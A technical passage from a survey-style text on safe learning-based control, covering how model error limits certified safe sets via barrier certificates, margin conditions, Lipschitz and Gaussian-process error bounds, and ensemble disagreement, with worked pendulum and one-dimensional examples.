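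The method has two limitations. First, the errors learned for one h are useful only for that h. Taylor and colleagues design h by hand and keep it fixed, but Luo and Ma change h every round, which also changes the direction of error that matters. Second, Taylor and colleagues assume that any h that works as a control barrier function for the rough model also works for the real system. They argue that this holds if the real system has the same actuation ability as the model. A pendulum whose motor is weaker than the model's could violate this assumption, because at some states no available torque would keep h high enough.

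*A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) shows that the guarantee weakens gradually if some error in h remains. Suppose the controller keeps the predicted rate of change of h at or above −kh for some constant k > 0, and |δ| is at most δ̄. The true rate of change is then at least −kh − δ̄. When h has fallen to −δ̄/k, this lower limit is zero, so h cannot fall any further. The system may leave C, but it stays in the slightly larger set where h ≥ −δ̄/k. With k = 2 and δ̄ = 0.1, for example, h never drops below −0.05. The system remains safe if the designer has drawn C with enough margin that this larger set contains no unsafe state.

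Taylor and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway that had to stay within one metre of its starting point, and on a real one with limits on pitch angle and pitch rate. In both cases, learning reduced the largest value of |δ| and so raised the guaranteed minimum of h. However, they computed this largest value from the trajectory the Segway took, whereas the theorem requires a bound that holds at every state. The measurements therefore support the mechanism but do not prove that the robot is safe on other trajectories.

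The same point applies in discrete time with a small adjustment, since the induction only requires h(f(s, π(s))) ≥ 0. Many methods still count the whole model error. Berkenkamp and colleagues multiply their total error bound by the Lipschitz constant of the Lyapunov function, which is valid but conservative because it treats every error as if it pointed in the worst direction.

### Convergence proofs and the interior

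A Lyapunov proof of convergence also needs the model to be accurate in the interior of the set, because v has to fall there too. An unmodelled error deep inside the set can make the convergence claim false. For example, if friction in the pivot is strong enough to hold the pole still at 0.05 radians, the pole stays safe but never reaches the vertical.

The accuracy requirement becomes stricter close to the target. There v is already near zero, so each step can reduce it only slightly, and an error bound of fixed size eventually exceeds the reduction. Near the edge of the level set, v may fall by a lot per step, which allows a larger error. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that their initial policy already stabilises the system in a small region around the target, so they don't have to prove stability there from the learned model.

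Proving only safety requires much less of the same function v. Setting h = c − v makes the level set {s : v(s) ≤ c} a candidate certified set, and the agent only has to show that v never rises above c. It doesn't have to show that v decreases at interior states from which a single step can't reach the edge. The proof for the pole that sticks at 0.05 radians would therefore establish safety, even though it would not establish convergence.

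### Claims that need wider accuracy

The induction shows that one policy is safe from one set of states. Other claims an agent might want to make require accurate predictions for more actions or for states outside the certified set.

To prove that a state is *irrecoverable*, an agent has to rule out every policy that might recover from it. For an upright pole moving at 2 radians per second, this requires knowing an upper limit on the motor's strength at every angle the pole passes as it falls. If the motor were three times as strong beyond 0.6 radians, it would catch the pole, and a careful agent can't rule this out from experience because it has no data from those angles. The agent doesn't need this proof to stay safe, because it can avoid every state it has not certified, whether or not the state is irrecoverable. As a result, it may avoid some states that would have been safe and rewarding.

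A proof that a certified set is the *largest possible* combines both kinds of claim: every state inside is viable, and every permitted state outside is irrecoverable. Wang and colleagues describe how to compute the largest set when the dynamics are known. Let l(s) be negative exactly on the unsafe states. The safety value V of each state then satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) },

and the largest set consists of the states with V(s) ≥ 0. The maximum runs over all actions, and the value of each state depends on the values of the states it can lead to, so an error at a single state can change the result far away. If an agent solves this equation with a learned model, it gets the largest set for the model. For the real system, the set may be too small, or it may include states from which the pole falls. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*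 computes the largest set that is safe under all the disturbances its model allows, which is a different thing from the largest set that is safe in reality.

*Untried actions* extend premise 3 from the policy's own action to every action the agent might take. When Luo and Ma's agent explores, it samples several actions from a noisy version of its certified policy and looks for one whose confidence set passes the certificate's check. If none passes, it takes the certified policy's action. The induction then works only if the confidence sets are also right for the sampled actions. The noise keeps most samples close to the certified policy, so the model mainly has to extrapolate to nearby actions. Sampling more actions makes it more likely that a model error will let a bad one pass. Eisele and colleagues' filter needs accuracy for a wider range of actions, because it lets any control policy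 choose any action the filter has not ruled out.

In continuous time, an agent can try new actions in the interior of the certified set without predicting their effects, as long as it switches to the safe policy at the boundary. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* lets its learning algorithm act freely in this way. A discrete-time agent can do the same in states from which no single action can take it out of the set. Nearer the boundary, it has to predict what a new action will do.

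*New starting states* are covered only if they are already in C. A certificate for a pole released at 0.3 radians doesn't cover a release at 0.6 unless C also contains that angle with its starting speed. Luo and Ma give a version of their formula for a range of starting states, in which h is positive on the whole range by construction. This satisfies premise 1 but makes premises 3 and 4 harder to meet, because C must then include every starting state and every state the policy reaches from there. If even one starting state is irrecoverable, no valid certificate exists, and any certificate an agent finds must rely on a wrong model.

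## How model error limits the size of the certified set

A safety proof needs error bounds only inside the certified set C, but the confidence set at each state in C must also fit inside C. As the confidence sets grow, fewer candidates for C meet this condition, and once the confidence sets are large enough, none do.

### The margin condition

Let e(s) be an error bound for the policy's action in state s, so the true next state lies within e(s) of the prediction f̂(s, π(s)). Let L_h be a Lipschitz constant of the certificate h, so the values of h at two states differ by at most L_h times the distance between them. Then

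h(f(s, π(s))) ≥ h(f̂(s, π(s))) − L_h e(s).

If the right-hand side is at least zero, the true next state is in C. The set C = {s : h(s) ≥ 0} is therefore forward invariant whenever

h(f̂(s, π(s))) ≥ L_h e(s) for every s in C.

The *margin condition* requires the policy to bring the predicted next state far enough inside the certified set C that the worst possible model error can't put the true next state outside it. The proof starts again from the true state at every step, so errors do not accumulate as they would in a long prediction.

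The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because L_h is the steepest slope of h and an error may occur where h is flatter. Luo and Ma avoid using L_h by searching for the lowest value of h over the confidence set.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a condition of the same form to supervise a neural network that controls the voltage of solar panels in a microgrid, a small electricity network that can run on its own. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the software predicts the value of h one step ahead with a Taylor expansion and subtracts an upper bound λ on the expansion's error. A simpler controller with a barrier certificate takes over if the result is not positive or if the state could leave the range in which λ is valid.

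λ is the largest error over all admissible states, but the margin costs little here because the expansion is accurate over such short steps. Damare and colleagues tested a controller that keeps raising the voltage towards the safety limit. Over 100 runs, the switch came after 127.4 steps on average, and without it the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2. The supervisor therefore intervened about three steps early, or 9 milliseconds.

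This λ covers only the error of the expansion and assumes that the microgrid equations are exact. When Damare and colleagues compared those equations with a detailed simulator, the voltages differed by 0.04% on average with only the solar panels connected. They later extended the design, called Bb-Simplex, to dynamics that are only approximately known. According to a talk announcement from Stony Brook University (2023), the error bound then enters both the definition of the barrier certificate and the switching condition. In the journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), switching still happens only a few control periods before a violation on average.

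### An example in one dimension

An invented system shows how the margin condition limits the set. The state is a single number x, the policy is already built in, and the next state is

g(x) = x/2 + x³/2.

States with |x| above 2 are unsafe. The system moves towards zero from any state with |x| below 1, and outward past 2 from any state with |x| above 1. The true safe interval is therefore |x| < 1, ignoring the two endpoints, where the state does not move.

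Suppose the model's predictions are exact, but the agent doesn't know this and has only an error bound e, the same for every x. To test the interval from −c to c, take h(x) = c − |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The margin condition is then c − |g(x)| ≥ e. It is hardest to meet at the ends of the interval, where it becomes

e ≤ c − g(c) = (c − c³)/2.

The right-hand side is the distance the system moves inward from the edge in one step. It is largest at c = 0.577, where it equals 0.192.

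| Error bound e | Smallest c that passes | Largest c that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | none | none |
| 0.19 | 0.523 | 0.630 |
| 0.15 | 0.339 | 0.786 |
| 0.10 | 0.209 | 0.879 |
| 0.05 | 0.101 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.990 |

The agent can still certify more than half of the safe interval at a bound of 0.192, but it can certify nothing at any higher bound, even though its predictions are perfect.

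Small intervals are not easier to certify. With e = 0.1, the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 fails, because the system moves from 0.1 to about 0.05 and an error of 0.1 could put it at 0.15. An agent that plans to certify a tiny set first and enlarge it later may therefore be unable to start.

Reducing the error bound helps most near the threshold. Cutting e from 0.19 to 0.15 extends the largest interval by about 0.16 on each side, but an equal cut from 0.05 to 0.01 extends it by only 0.044. For small e the largest c is roughly 1 − e, so replacing a model with a bound of 0.01 with a perfect one would add only another 0.01. Any positive e leaves some states near the edge uncertified. Because an agent can learn the dynamics only to a nonzero tolerance in finite time, Prajapat and colleagues limit their exploration goal to policies that satisfy the constraints with a margin ε.

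The calculation uses the error bound only for |x| ≤ c. If the bound were 0.1 for |x| ≤ 0.879 and 100 everywhere else, that interval would still be certified. The bound has to be as tight as 0.1 only near the edge of the interval and could be much looser in the middle. At x = 0.5 the predicted next state is 0.3125, so any bound up to 0.566 would be enough, and at x = 0 the limit is 0.879.

The choice of h also matters, even between functions that describe the same interval. The function h(x) = c² − x² is positive on the same states as c − |x|, but its slope grows from zero in the middle to 2c at the edge. If the margin condition uses the steepest slope, 2c, the threshold falls from 0.192 to 0.161. An agent with an error bound of 0.17 would then certify an interval with c − |x| but nothing with c² − x².

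### The threshold in other systems

Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive formulas for disturbance sizes above which no policy can keep the state of a linear system within its limits. The next state is a matrix times the current state, plus another matrix times the action, plus a disturbance from a set of fixed shape and adjustable size. The controller must handle the worst disturbance in the set, just as a certificate must hold for the worst next state in a confidence set. For unstable systems, the critical size depends largely on how fast the state grows without control.

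They also describe a standard way to find the largest certifiable set. The procedure starts with all permitted states, removes every state from which no action is guaranteed to keep the system in the remaining set, and repeats. If the set ever becomes empty, no certifiable set exists. The procedure also works for the one-dimensional system, which has no choice of action. With e = 0.2, the interval from −2 to 2 shrinks to ±1.32 after one pass and ±0.67 after ten, and it is empty after 37. With e = 0.1, it settles at ±0.879.

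### When a new model cannot shrink the set

After each round the agent refits its model, and one might expect a better model to give a larger certified set. There is one case in which the largest certifiable set certainly can't shrink. Suppose that, for every state and action, the new confidence set Fₙ₊₁(s, a) lies inside the old one, Fₙ(s, a). Let C be any set that passed the check in round n under the policy π. For every s in C,

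Fₙ₊₁(s, π(s)) ⊆ Fₙ(s, π(s)) ⊆ C,

so C passes again in round n + 1.

The union of all sets that pass in round n is the largest set that passes in that round. Any state in the union belongs to one of these sets, which also contains the state's confidence set, so the union contains that confidence set. The union contains no unsafe state, because none of these sets does. It therefore passes the check, and no larger set can, because the union already contains every set that passes. By the first step, the union also passes in round n + 1, so the largest set of round n + 1 contains it.

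This proof assumes a fixed policy, but it also works if the agent may choose any action whose confidence set lies in C. The proof does not show that a search will find the largest set, and an agent that trains a neural network as its certificate may miss that set in either round.

Retraining a model usually does not produce confidence sets nested inside the old ones. In the one-dimensional example, a model with exact predictions and an error bound of 0.1 allows c = 0.879. Suppose retraining reduces the bound to 0.08 but moves the predictions near the edge 0.04 too far from zero. The new confidence sets are narrower and still contain the true next state, but at the right-hand edge they extend to g(x) + 0.12 instead of g(x) + 0.10. The largest c therefore falls to 0.846, and the certified set shrinks even though the error bound is tighter.

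The agent can restore nesting by keeping only the next states that both the old and the new model allow. If both confidence sets contain the true next state, so does their intersection. In the example, the intersection ends at g(x) + 0.10, and the agent keeps the whole interval up to 0.879.

The disadvantage of intersecting confidence sets is that if any earlier set missed the true next state, every later intersection misses it too. The agent therefore needs bounds that hold jointly over all rounds, like those of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

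More accurate predictions may not enlarge the certified set if the error bound stays the same. Suppose the model's predictions near the edge are 0.05 too close to zero and the bound is 0.1. The confidence sets reach only 0.05 beyond the true next state on the outward side, so the largest c the agent can certify is 0.946. This certificate is valid because the actual error is within the bound. If more training removes the 0.05 error without changing the bound, the confidence sets reach 0.1 beyond the true next state, and the largest c drops to 0.879. If the original predictions had been 0.05 too far from zero, the same correction would have raised the largest c from 0.786 to 0.879. The margin condition does not include the actual error, so learning enlarges the set only if it lowers the bound or moves the predictions toward zero.

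### Limits other than model error

Even with a perfect model, the certified set is often much smaller than the set of permitted states, partly because the motor's strength is limited. The pendulum's motor can stop an upright pole moving at up to 1.56 radians per second, and more data cannot raise that limit. By the same calculation, a motor twice as strong could stop it at up to 3.20 radians per second.

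A stronger motor also allows more model error. In another invented system, the next state is 1.5x plus an action between −0.3 and 0.3, with an error of at most e. From the edge c of the interval from −c to c, the best action brings the predicted state to 1.5c − 0.3, so the interval passes only if c ≤ 2(0.3 − e). It must also satisfy c ≥ e, because the action is chosen before the error is known. Both conditions can hold only if e is at most 0.2. With e = 0.1, the largest c is 0.4. If the action could range from −0.6 to 0.6, the largest c at the same error would be 1.0, and an interval could pass with e as high as 0.4.

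In this system, reducing e by 0.01 always adds 0.02 to c, down to a perfect model. The diminishing returns in the cubic example are therefore a property of that system, not of model error in general.

The policy limits the set in the same way, because a certificate covers only what the policy does. In the linear system with e = 0.05, the certified interval extends up to 0.2 under a policy that never uses more than half of the available action, and up to 0.5 under the best policy.

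When the dynamics are known, a good policy can make the certified set nearly as large as possible. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a backup policy to bring a simulated vehicle, within three seconds, into a small set of states already known to be safe. On a grid of positions and headings at 5 metres per second, the policy succeeds from 98.18% of the largest set that a numerical method finds.

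Even with a perfect model, the form of the certificate can exclude states that the policy handles well. Taylor and colleagues' certificate for the Segway contains the squared pitch rate, so it takes the same value whether the robot is tipping over or coming back up. A certificate of this form could not cover Luo and Ma's upright task, in which the pole starts at a lean and moves towards the vertical. Any set of this shape that contains the starting state also contains the state in which the pole has the same lean and speed but is falling away from the vertical, and from there the pole cannot recover.

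More flexible shapes reduce this loss. Damare and colleagues start from the largest level set of a Lyapunov function that fits within the voltage limits, then expand beyond it with a polynomial certificate that can take other shapes. Their final certificates have between 41 and 92 terms. Simple shapes lose less in linear systems. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) proves that the largest invariant set there is convex whenever the set of permitted states is convex.

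*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists discretisation as a source of conservatism, alongside Lipschitz bounds and uncertainty estimates. An agent that checks only grid points needs an extra margin for the states between them. In the cubic example, if the grid points are 0.02 apart, each state is within 0.01 of a grid point. The slope of g is at most 2 in the safe interval, so the value of g at a state can differ from its value at the nearest grid point by up to 0.02. Adding this margin to an error bound of 0.1 gives 0.12, which lowers the largest c from 0.879 to about 0.85.

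### Measured set sizes

In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026), Oh, Kim and colleagues varied the error bound while keeping the data and mean predictions fixed, as in the one-dimensional example. Their system has two state variables and one control, and it is unsafe when the first variable leaves the range from −1 to 1. They drew the true dynamics at random from a Gaussian process, fitted a model to 100 noise-free observations, and computed the states from which the system can stay safe for one unit of time. The error bound is the model's uncertainty multiplied by a scaling factor β.

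One choice of β comes from a mathematical inequality and covers all states and controls. The other comes from random samples of the fitted model and covers only the grid on which the computer solves the problem. The table shows the share of the truly safe states that each choice recovered.

| Required probability that the bound holds | β for the grid | Share recovered | β for all states | Share recovered |
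|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.26 | 78.8% | 5.48 | 69.8% |
| 0.9 | 4.73 | 74.6% | 6.45 | 63.0% |
| 0.99 | 5.32 | 70.9% | 7.33 | 54.5% |
| 0.999 | 5.63 | 68.3% | 8.02 | 48.7% |

Raising β from 4.26 to 8.02 shrank the certified set by 30 percentage points, or about 8 points for each unit of β. The decline is fairly even, with no apparent threshold in this range. Much of the loss in the right-hand columns comes from the inequality being loose. When Oh and colleagues set the required probability to 0.5, the resulting bound held on the grid with a probability of 0.997. At a required probability of 0.999, covering all states instead of only the grid shrank the set by almost 20 percentage points, with the same model and data.

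Oh and colleagues also ran an earlier method on the same data. It bounds the error at unvisited states with one Lipschitz constant for the whole space instead of a Gaussian process. Even with a constant computed from the true dynamics, which a learning agent would not have, it recovered only 51.3%. The Gaussian process recovered more than that with every β in the table except the largest.

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, compared different kinds of error bounds on a simulated pendulum. They trained an ensemble of five neural networks on 300 samples and computed the states from which the pole can stay within 0.6π radians of the vertical for 0.7 seconds. When they ignored model error by using only the mean prediction, the computed set included unsafe states. They then measured the model's errors on 5,000 further samples and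 derived a single bound for all states, designed to cover 95% of cases. With this bound the computed set was empty, as it was for the linearised pendulum with a global bound.

Wang, Borquez and Bansal's own method allows an error of up to three standard deviations of the ensemble's predictions, which varies with the state and the control. The resulting set was non-empty and lay entirely inside the true one. A variant that assumed the worst control, whichever one was chosen, gave a smaller set. When they repeated the comparison with different amounts of training data, their method recovered the largest share of the true set each time. However, the ensemble's spread lacks the single bound's coverage guarantee, which holds on average over new samples.

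They also tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which carried a load at constant speed and had to stay inside a rectangle. They trained the networks on 120 drives of about five seconds each. The robot left the rectangle from each of two starting states marked as safe using the mean prediction alone, but stayed inside from two nearby states in the smaller set that allowed for model error.

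The guarantee still depends on calibrated bounds, and Wang, Borquez and Bansal acknowledge that the ensemble's spread may not accurately reflect the model's actual errors.

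## Extending an error bound from visited states to nearby ones

An agent can measure its model's error only in states it has visited, by comparing each prediction with the recorded next state. The margin condition requires an error bound at every state in the certified set, but the agent has not visited most of them.

The recorded data alone do not limit the model's error at unvisited states. If dynamics f fit the recorded transitions, they still fit equally well after the value of f at an unvisited state is changed to any other value. Any error bound at an unvisited state therefore depends on an assumption about how f behaves between data points.

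A very strong assumption is that the agent knows the formula for the dynamics and lacks only the coefficients. If it knows that the pendulum's acceleration is A sin θ + Bτ, two exact measurements near the vertical (one with the motor off, one with it on) determine A and B, and the model is then right even for a pole hanging down. But if the pivot has friction, the formula is wrong, and the bound derived from it may be wrong at every angle. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen et al., 2025) assumes polynomial dynamics with coefficients drawn from a known probability distribution. Its method draws many sets of coefficients that explain the measurements, searches for a certificate that works for some of these sets, and tests it on the rest. The paper points out that methods that build a certificate directly from recorded trajectories,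 without a model, cannot infer how the system behaves outside the data.

Most safe learning methods assume only that the dynamics, or the model's errors, change gradually between nearby states, which is a weaker assumption than a formula for the dynamics.

### Lipschitz bounds

Suppose the difference between the true dynamics f and the model f̂ has a Lipschitz constant L. For any recorded state and action (sᵢ, aᵢ), the error at another pair (s, a) then satisfies

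e(s, a) ≤ e(sᵢ, aᵢ) + L · ‖(s, a) − (sᵢ, aᵢ)‖.

This holds for every data point, so the agent can compute the right-hand side for all of them and use the lowest value. The distance includes the action, so trying a new action in a familiar state also raises the bound.

L describes how fast the model's *error* changes, which may be much slower than the dynamics change. For the linearised pendulum, the velocity error after one step is 0.75 |θ − sin θ|. Suppose the data cover angles up to 0.1 radians, and the agent wants a bound at 0.3. The slope of the error is at most 0.062 for angles up to 0.41 radians, so the bound is 0.0001 + 0.062 × 0.2, or about 0.0126 radians per second. The true error is 0.0034. An agent without a model could predict the next velocity by reusing the nearest recorded one. The true next velocity changes by up to 0.75 per radian, so that agent's bound would be 0.75 × 0.2,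 or 0.15.

The bound also depends on the region over which L has to hold. Over the full circle, the error's slope reaches 1.5, and using L = 1.5 would give a bound of 0.30 at 0.3 radians, twice the bound without any model.

### Estimating the constant and choosing a trusted region

The agent does not know L, because L depends on f. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* estimates it from samples:

1. Draw many random pairs of points from the region of interest, and divide the difference in model error between the two points by the distance between them.
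2. Record the largest of these slopes, and repeat the procedure for many batches of pairs.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the recorded maxima.
4. Take that upper limit as the estimate of L, and add a margin so that the result exceeds the true L with a chosen probability.

A statistical test checks whether the maxima fit the distribution, and the method stops if they do not. Extreme value theory justifies this distribution only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch, so the stated probability is approximate. In the experiments, that probability is 97.5% for each constant. The full guarantee needs three constants, so it holds for all future time with probability 0.975³, or about 93%.

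The samples must be independent and come from the whole region. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot that must never fail can't sample so freely, because some of the states and actions may be dangerous.

This paper and Chou and colleagues both define a *trusted region*, the set of all states and actions within a distance r of some training point. The error bound is the training error plus L times the distance to the data. In the one-dimensional example, the largest training error is 0.1161, L is 0.1919, and every point of the interval is within 0.3633 of the data, which gives the bound of 0.1859.

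*Planning with Learned Dynamics* keeps each predicted next state close enough to a training point that the ball of possible errors around it fits inside the trusted region. This requires the radius r to be larger than the error bound, which is at most the training error plus L · r. If L is 1 or more, increasing r raises the bound by at least as much, so no radius is large enough and the algorithm reports failure. With an L of 0.1919 and a training error of 0.1161, any r above 0.144 works.

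Chou and colleagues choose r by trial. They start with the smallest radius that joins the data into one connected region, and increase it for as long as their controller provably keeps the robot near its planned path. They then pick whichever of these radii leaves the planner the most room after subtracting the possible deviation from the path. They also add the steepest observed slope of the error to the network's training loss, which favours models whose errors change slowly.

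### Tests on simulated robots

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* tested its planner on three simulated systems. For a two-dimensional system with 9,000 training points, the guaranteed bound on deviation from the plan was 0.215, and the largest deviation in 70 runs was 0.199. When the planner used the same kind of model but ignored the trusted region, the largest deviation in a run averaged 8.7. For a quadrotor with nine million training points, the bound was 0.134 and the largest deviation was about 0.01. A seven-joint robot arm moved from below a table to above it in 20 runs without a collision, with a bound of 0.111 and a largest deviation of 0.107. The bound was close to the largest deviation for the two-dimensional system and the arm, but more than ten times the largest deviation for the quadrotor.

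The paper's method requires a robot with at least as many controls as state variables, a requirement that Chou and colleagues remove. They compared their method with four alternatives that used a different error bound, ignored the trusted region, or both. Their test systems were a car, a quadrotor with fewer controls than states, and a rope with 22 state variables, which a robot drags by one end. The table shows the number of trials in which the system left the tube that was supposed to contain it.

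| Error bound | Plan stays in trusted region | Car (50 trials) | Quadrotor (65 trials) | Rope (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with distance from data | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | yes | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any trial | 6 |
| Largest training error | no | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Grows with distance from data | no | 43 | 65 | 9 |

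The largest error on the training data is not a safe bound even close to the data, as the rope experiment shows. The plans stayed inside the trusted region, but the model error there could exceed this bound, and the rope left its tube in six of ten trials. In the task that Chou and colleagues describe in detail, the controller made such large corrections to return to the plan that the rope left the trusted region and became unstable. On the quadrotor, the same bound was too conservative to allow any plan.

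### A constant that is too low

The last row of the table shows the effect of underestimating L. These plans used the same formula and constant as the successful method, but went outside the region for which Chou and colleagues had estimated L. The error changed faster there, and the system left its tube in 117 of 125 trials.

A cautious agent is likely to make this mistake if it estimates L from its own experience. Up to 0.1 radians, the error of the linearised pendulum has a slope of at most 0.0037. An agent that extended this slope to 0.3 radians would compute a bound of about 0.0009, but the true error there is 0.0034. The bound would be correct at every state the agent had visited, and more data from the same range would not correct the low estimate of L.

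Both papers address this by estimating L over the whole region where the agent will use it, adding a margin, and estimating L again whenever the region grows. For the quadrotor, the margin raised L from 0.205 to 0.216. The margin covers only chance variation in the samples, so it would not help an agent whose samples all come from the wrong region. An agent that cannot safely sample the new region needs to use physics to limit the slope of the error. For the pendulum, knowing that gravity contributes at most 15 radians per second squared per radian of lean is enough to limit that slope everywhere, although the resulting bound is looser.

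### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process replaces the single constant with a *kernel*, a function k(z, z′) that specifies how closely the unknown function's values at inputs z and z′ are related. Each input is a state together with an action. A common kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the relation weakens as d grows.

For exact measurements y at inputs z₁ to z_N, the prediction μ and uncertainty σ at a new input z are given by

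μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ y and σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(z),

where the matrix K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, and the vector k(z) holds those between z and each measured input.

With the kernel above and a single measurement, σ² is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²). The uncertainty σ is 0.10 at a distance of 0.1ℓ from the measurement, 0.47 at 0.5ℓ, 0.80 at ℓ and 0.99 at 2ℓ. Close to the data it grows almost in proportion to distance, like a Lipschitz bound. Further away it levels off at 1, its value before the agent had any data.

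σ becomes an error bound only after multiplication by the scaling factor β. One way to obtain β is to assume that the unknown function is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, or a limit of such sums. Every function of this kind has a norm, which is large if the function is tall or changes abruptly. The function 2k(c, z), a single bump of height 2 centred at c, has norm 2. If the norm is at most B and the measurements are exact, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

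|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ B σ(z) for every input z,

so β can equal B. Noisy measurements add a second term, which grows with the noise and with the certainty required. The locations of the data determine σ, but B has to come from the designer.

*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2023) uses a bound of this type to supervise a learning agent. It defines a safety index φ that must stay at or below zero. Before each action, the safeguard calculates φ at the predicted next state and adds L_φ βσ, where L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of φ. If the total is too high, the safeguard searches for a similar action with a lower total. This check is the margin condition with the opposite sign.

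Their method keeps every extrapolation short by measuring one transition at each point of a grid that covers the whole state space. For a simulated two-joint arm beside a wall, they refined the grid until every state was within 0.174 of a measured one, which took 2,516 transitions. In simulations of 2,000 steps (two seconds), the computed upper limit on φ stayed above the true value of φ.

Zhao and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the Lipschitz constants of the arm's dynamics are known, and it requires grid data collected in advance. Under their theorem, safety holds at each step with probability 1 − δ, where δ is 1% for the arm. The same probability applies to a whole run only if the underlying error bound holds for all states jointly. Grids also become impractical as the number of state variables grows. For the larger tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation problems,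 Zhao and colleagues switched to a deep Gaussian process, for which the error bound no longer holds. The safeguarded agent still committed about 1% as many violations as an unprotected one.

### A kernel that is too smooth

A length scale that is too long makes the Gaussian process overconfident between data points. Suppose the correct length scale is 1 and the agent assumes 3. At a distance of 1 from a single measurement, the agent calculates an uncertainty of 0.32 when it should be 0.80. With the same β, its confidence interval is less than half as wide as it should be.

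The formula for σ² contains the measured inputs but not the measured values y. For a fixed kernel, measurements far from the predictions therefore give the same uncertainty as measurements at the same inputs that match them. The agent has to check for such mismatches separately, for example by counting how many new measurements fall outside the intervals it computed beforehand. If too many do, it can refit the length scale or raise β. This check works only where the agent collects data, so it can't detect that a function becomes rougher just beyond the visited states.

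It is safer to choose a deliberately short length scale. For this kernel, a shorter length scale allows every function that a longer one does, but with a larger norm. Halving the length scale ℓ raises the norm by a factor of at most √2 for one input variable, and at most 2.8 for the pendulum's three (angle, velocity and torque). A designer who is unsure of ℓ can therefore halve it and raise B by that factor. The bound remains valid, but the intervals widen and the certified set shrinks.

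### Ensembles

Each network in an ensemble usually trains on a different random resample of the same data. The networks' predictions are similar near the data but can differ further away. Luo and Ma use this disagreement to build a confidence set from the networks' mean predictions, while Wang, Borquez and Bansal use the range within three standard deviations of the mean.

Disagreement can also determine where the agent may use the model, as with Eisele and colleagues' threshold. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, call the states and actions where disagreement is below such a threshold the *certain area*, and stop any simulated trajectory that leaves it. In an example they reproduce, model error and disagreement are low near the training data and rise away from it. They conclude that disagreement is a good indicator of model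 error if the networks have enough capacity to represent the dynamics.

A safety proof needs a bound on the error inside the certain area, which the threshold does not provide. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a safety filter called UPSi. The filter uses several networks, each of which predicts the next state and the size of the random noise in the system. UPSi divides the noise variance by the sum of the noise variance and the variance between the networks' predictions, and it trusts the model where this ratio is high. For a single state variable, if noise and disagreement between the networks both have a standard deviation of 0.01, the ratio is 0.5. If the noise rises to 0.03 and the disagreement stays the same, the ratio is 0.9. A noisier system can therefore pass the test with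 larger disagreement.

In the trusted set, UPSi builds its confidence sets from the noise estimate and an allowance for the error in its linear approximation. It leaves out the disagreement among its networks. The proof that these confidence sets contain the real next states assumes that the average prediction inside the trusted set is correct and that no network underestimates the noise. It also requires the dynamics to be twice differentiable, with known limits on how fast their slope can change. The proof is rigorous given these assumptions, but the first is very close to what an agent would want to learn from a calibrated model. The published training experiments use a simplified version of the filter.

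### Networks that agree on a wrong prediction

Suppose every member of an ensemble were a straight line through the origin, fitted to exact measurements of the pendulum's acceleration at different angles up to 0.1 radians. All the fitted slopes would lie between 14.975 and 15. At 1.5 radians, the predicted changes in velocity over one step would differ by at most 0.002 radians per second, but each would be wrong by about 0.375, nearly 200 times the disagreement.

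*Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error "model inadequacy". More data usually leads all the networks to the same best parameters, so their disagreement goes to zero, but if the model's structure cannot represent the dynamics, even those parameters give wrong predictions. Neural networks are far more flexible than straight lines, so the problem should be milder for them within the range of the training data. Outside that range, networks with the same architecture and training method may still extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

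Models that learn from camera images predict in a compressed internal representation called a latent state. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the latent model of Dreamer, a widely used learning algorithm. They found that disagreement between the networks reflected local uncertainty but did not reliably measure the error that builds up over long predictions. The predicted trajectories drifted towards latent states with plenty of training data, where disagreement fell even as the predictions moved further from reality. A certificate that checks one step at a time avoids this build-up if the agent can observe the true state after every step, but a camera image may not fully reveal that state.

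Agents can test for shared errors by holding back a whole region of the data, such as all angles between 0.08 and 0.1 radians, and checking whether the networks' disagreement covers their errors there. The usual test, which holds back a random tenth of the transitions, is too easy because each one probably has close neighbours in the training data. Agents can also require both low disagreement and a short distance to the data before trusting a prediction. With a trusted radius of 0.2 radians, the agent in the straight-line example would reject the predictions at 1.5 radians however well they agreed.

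### A foot striking the ground

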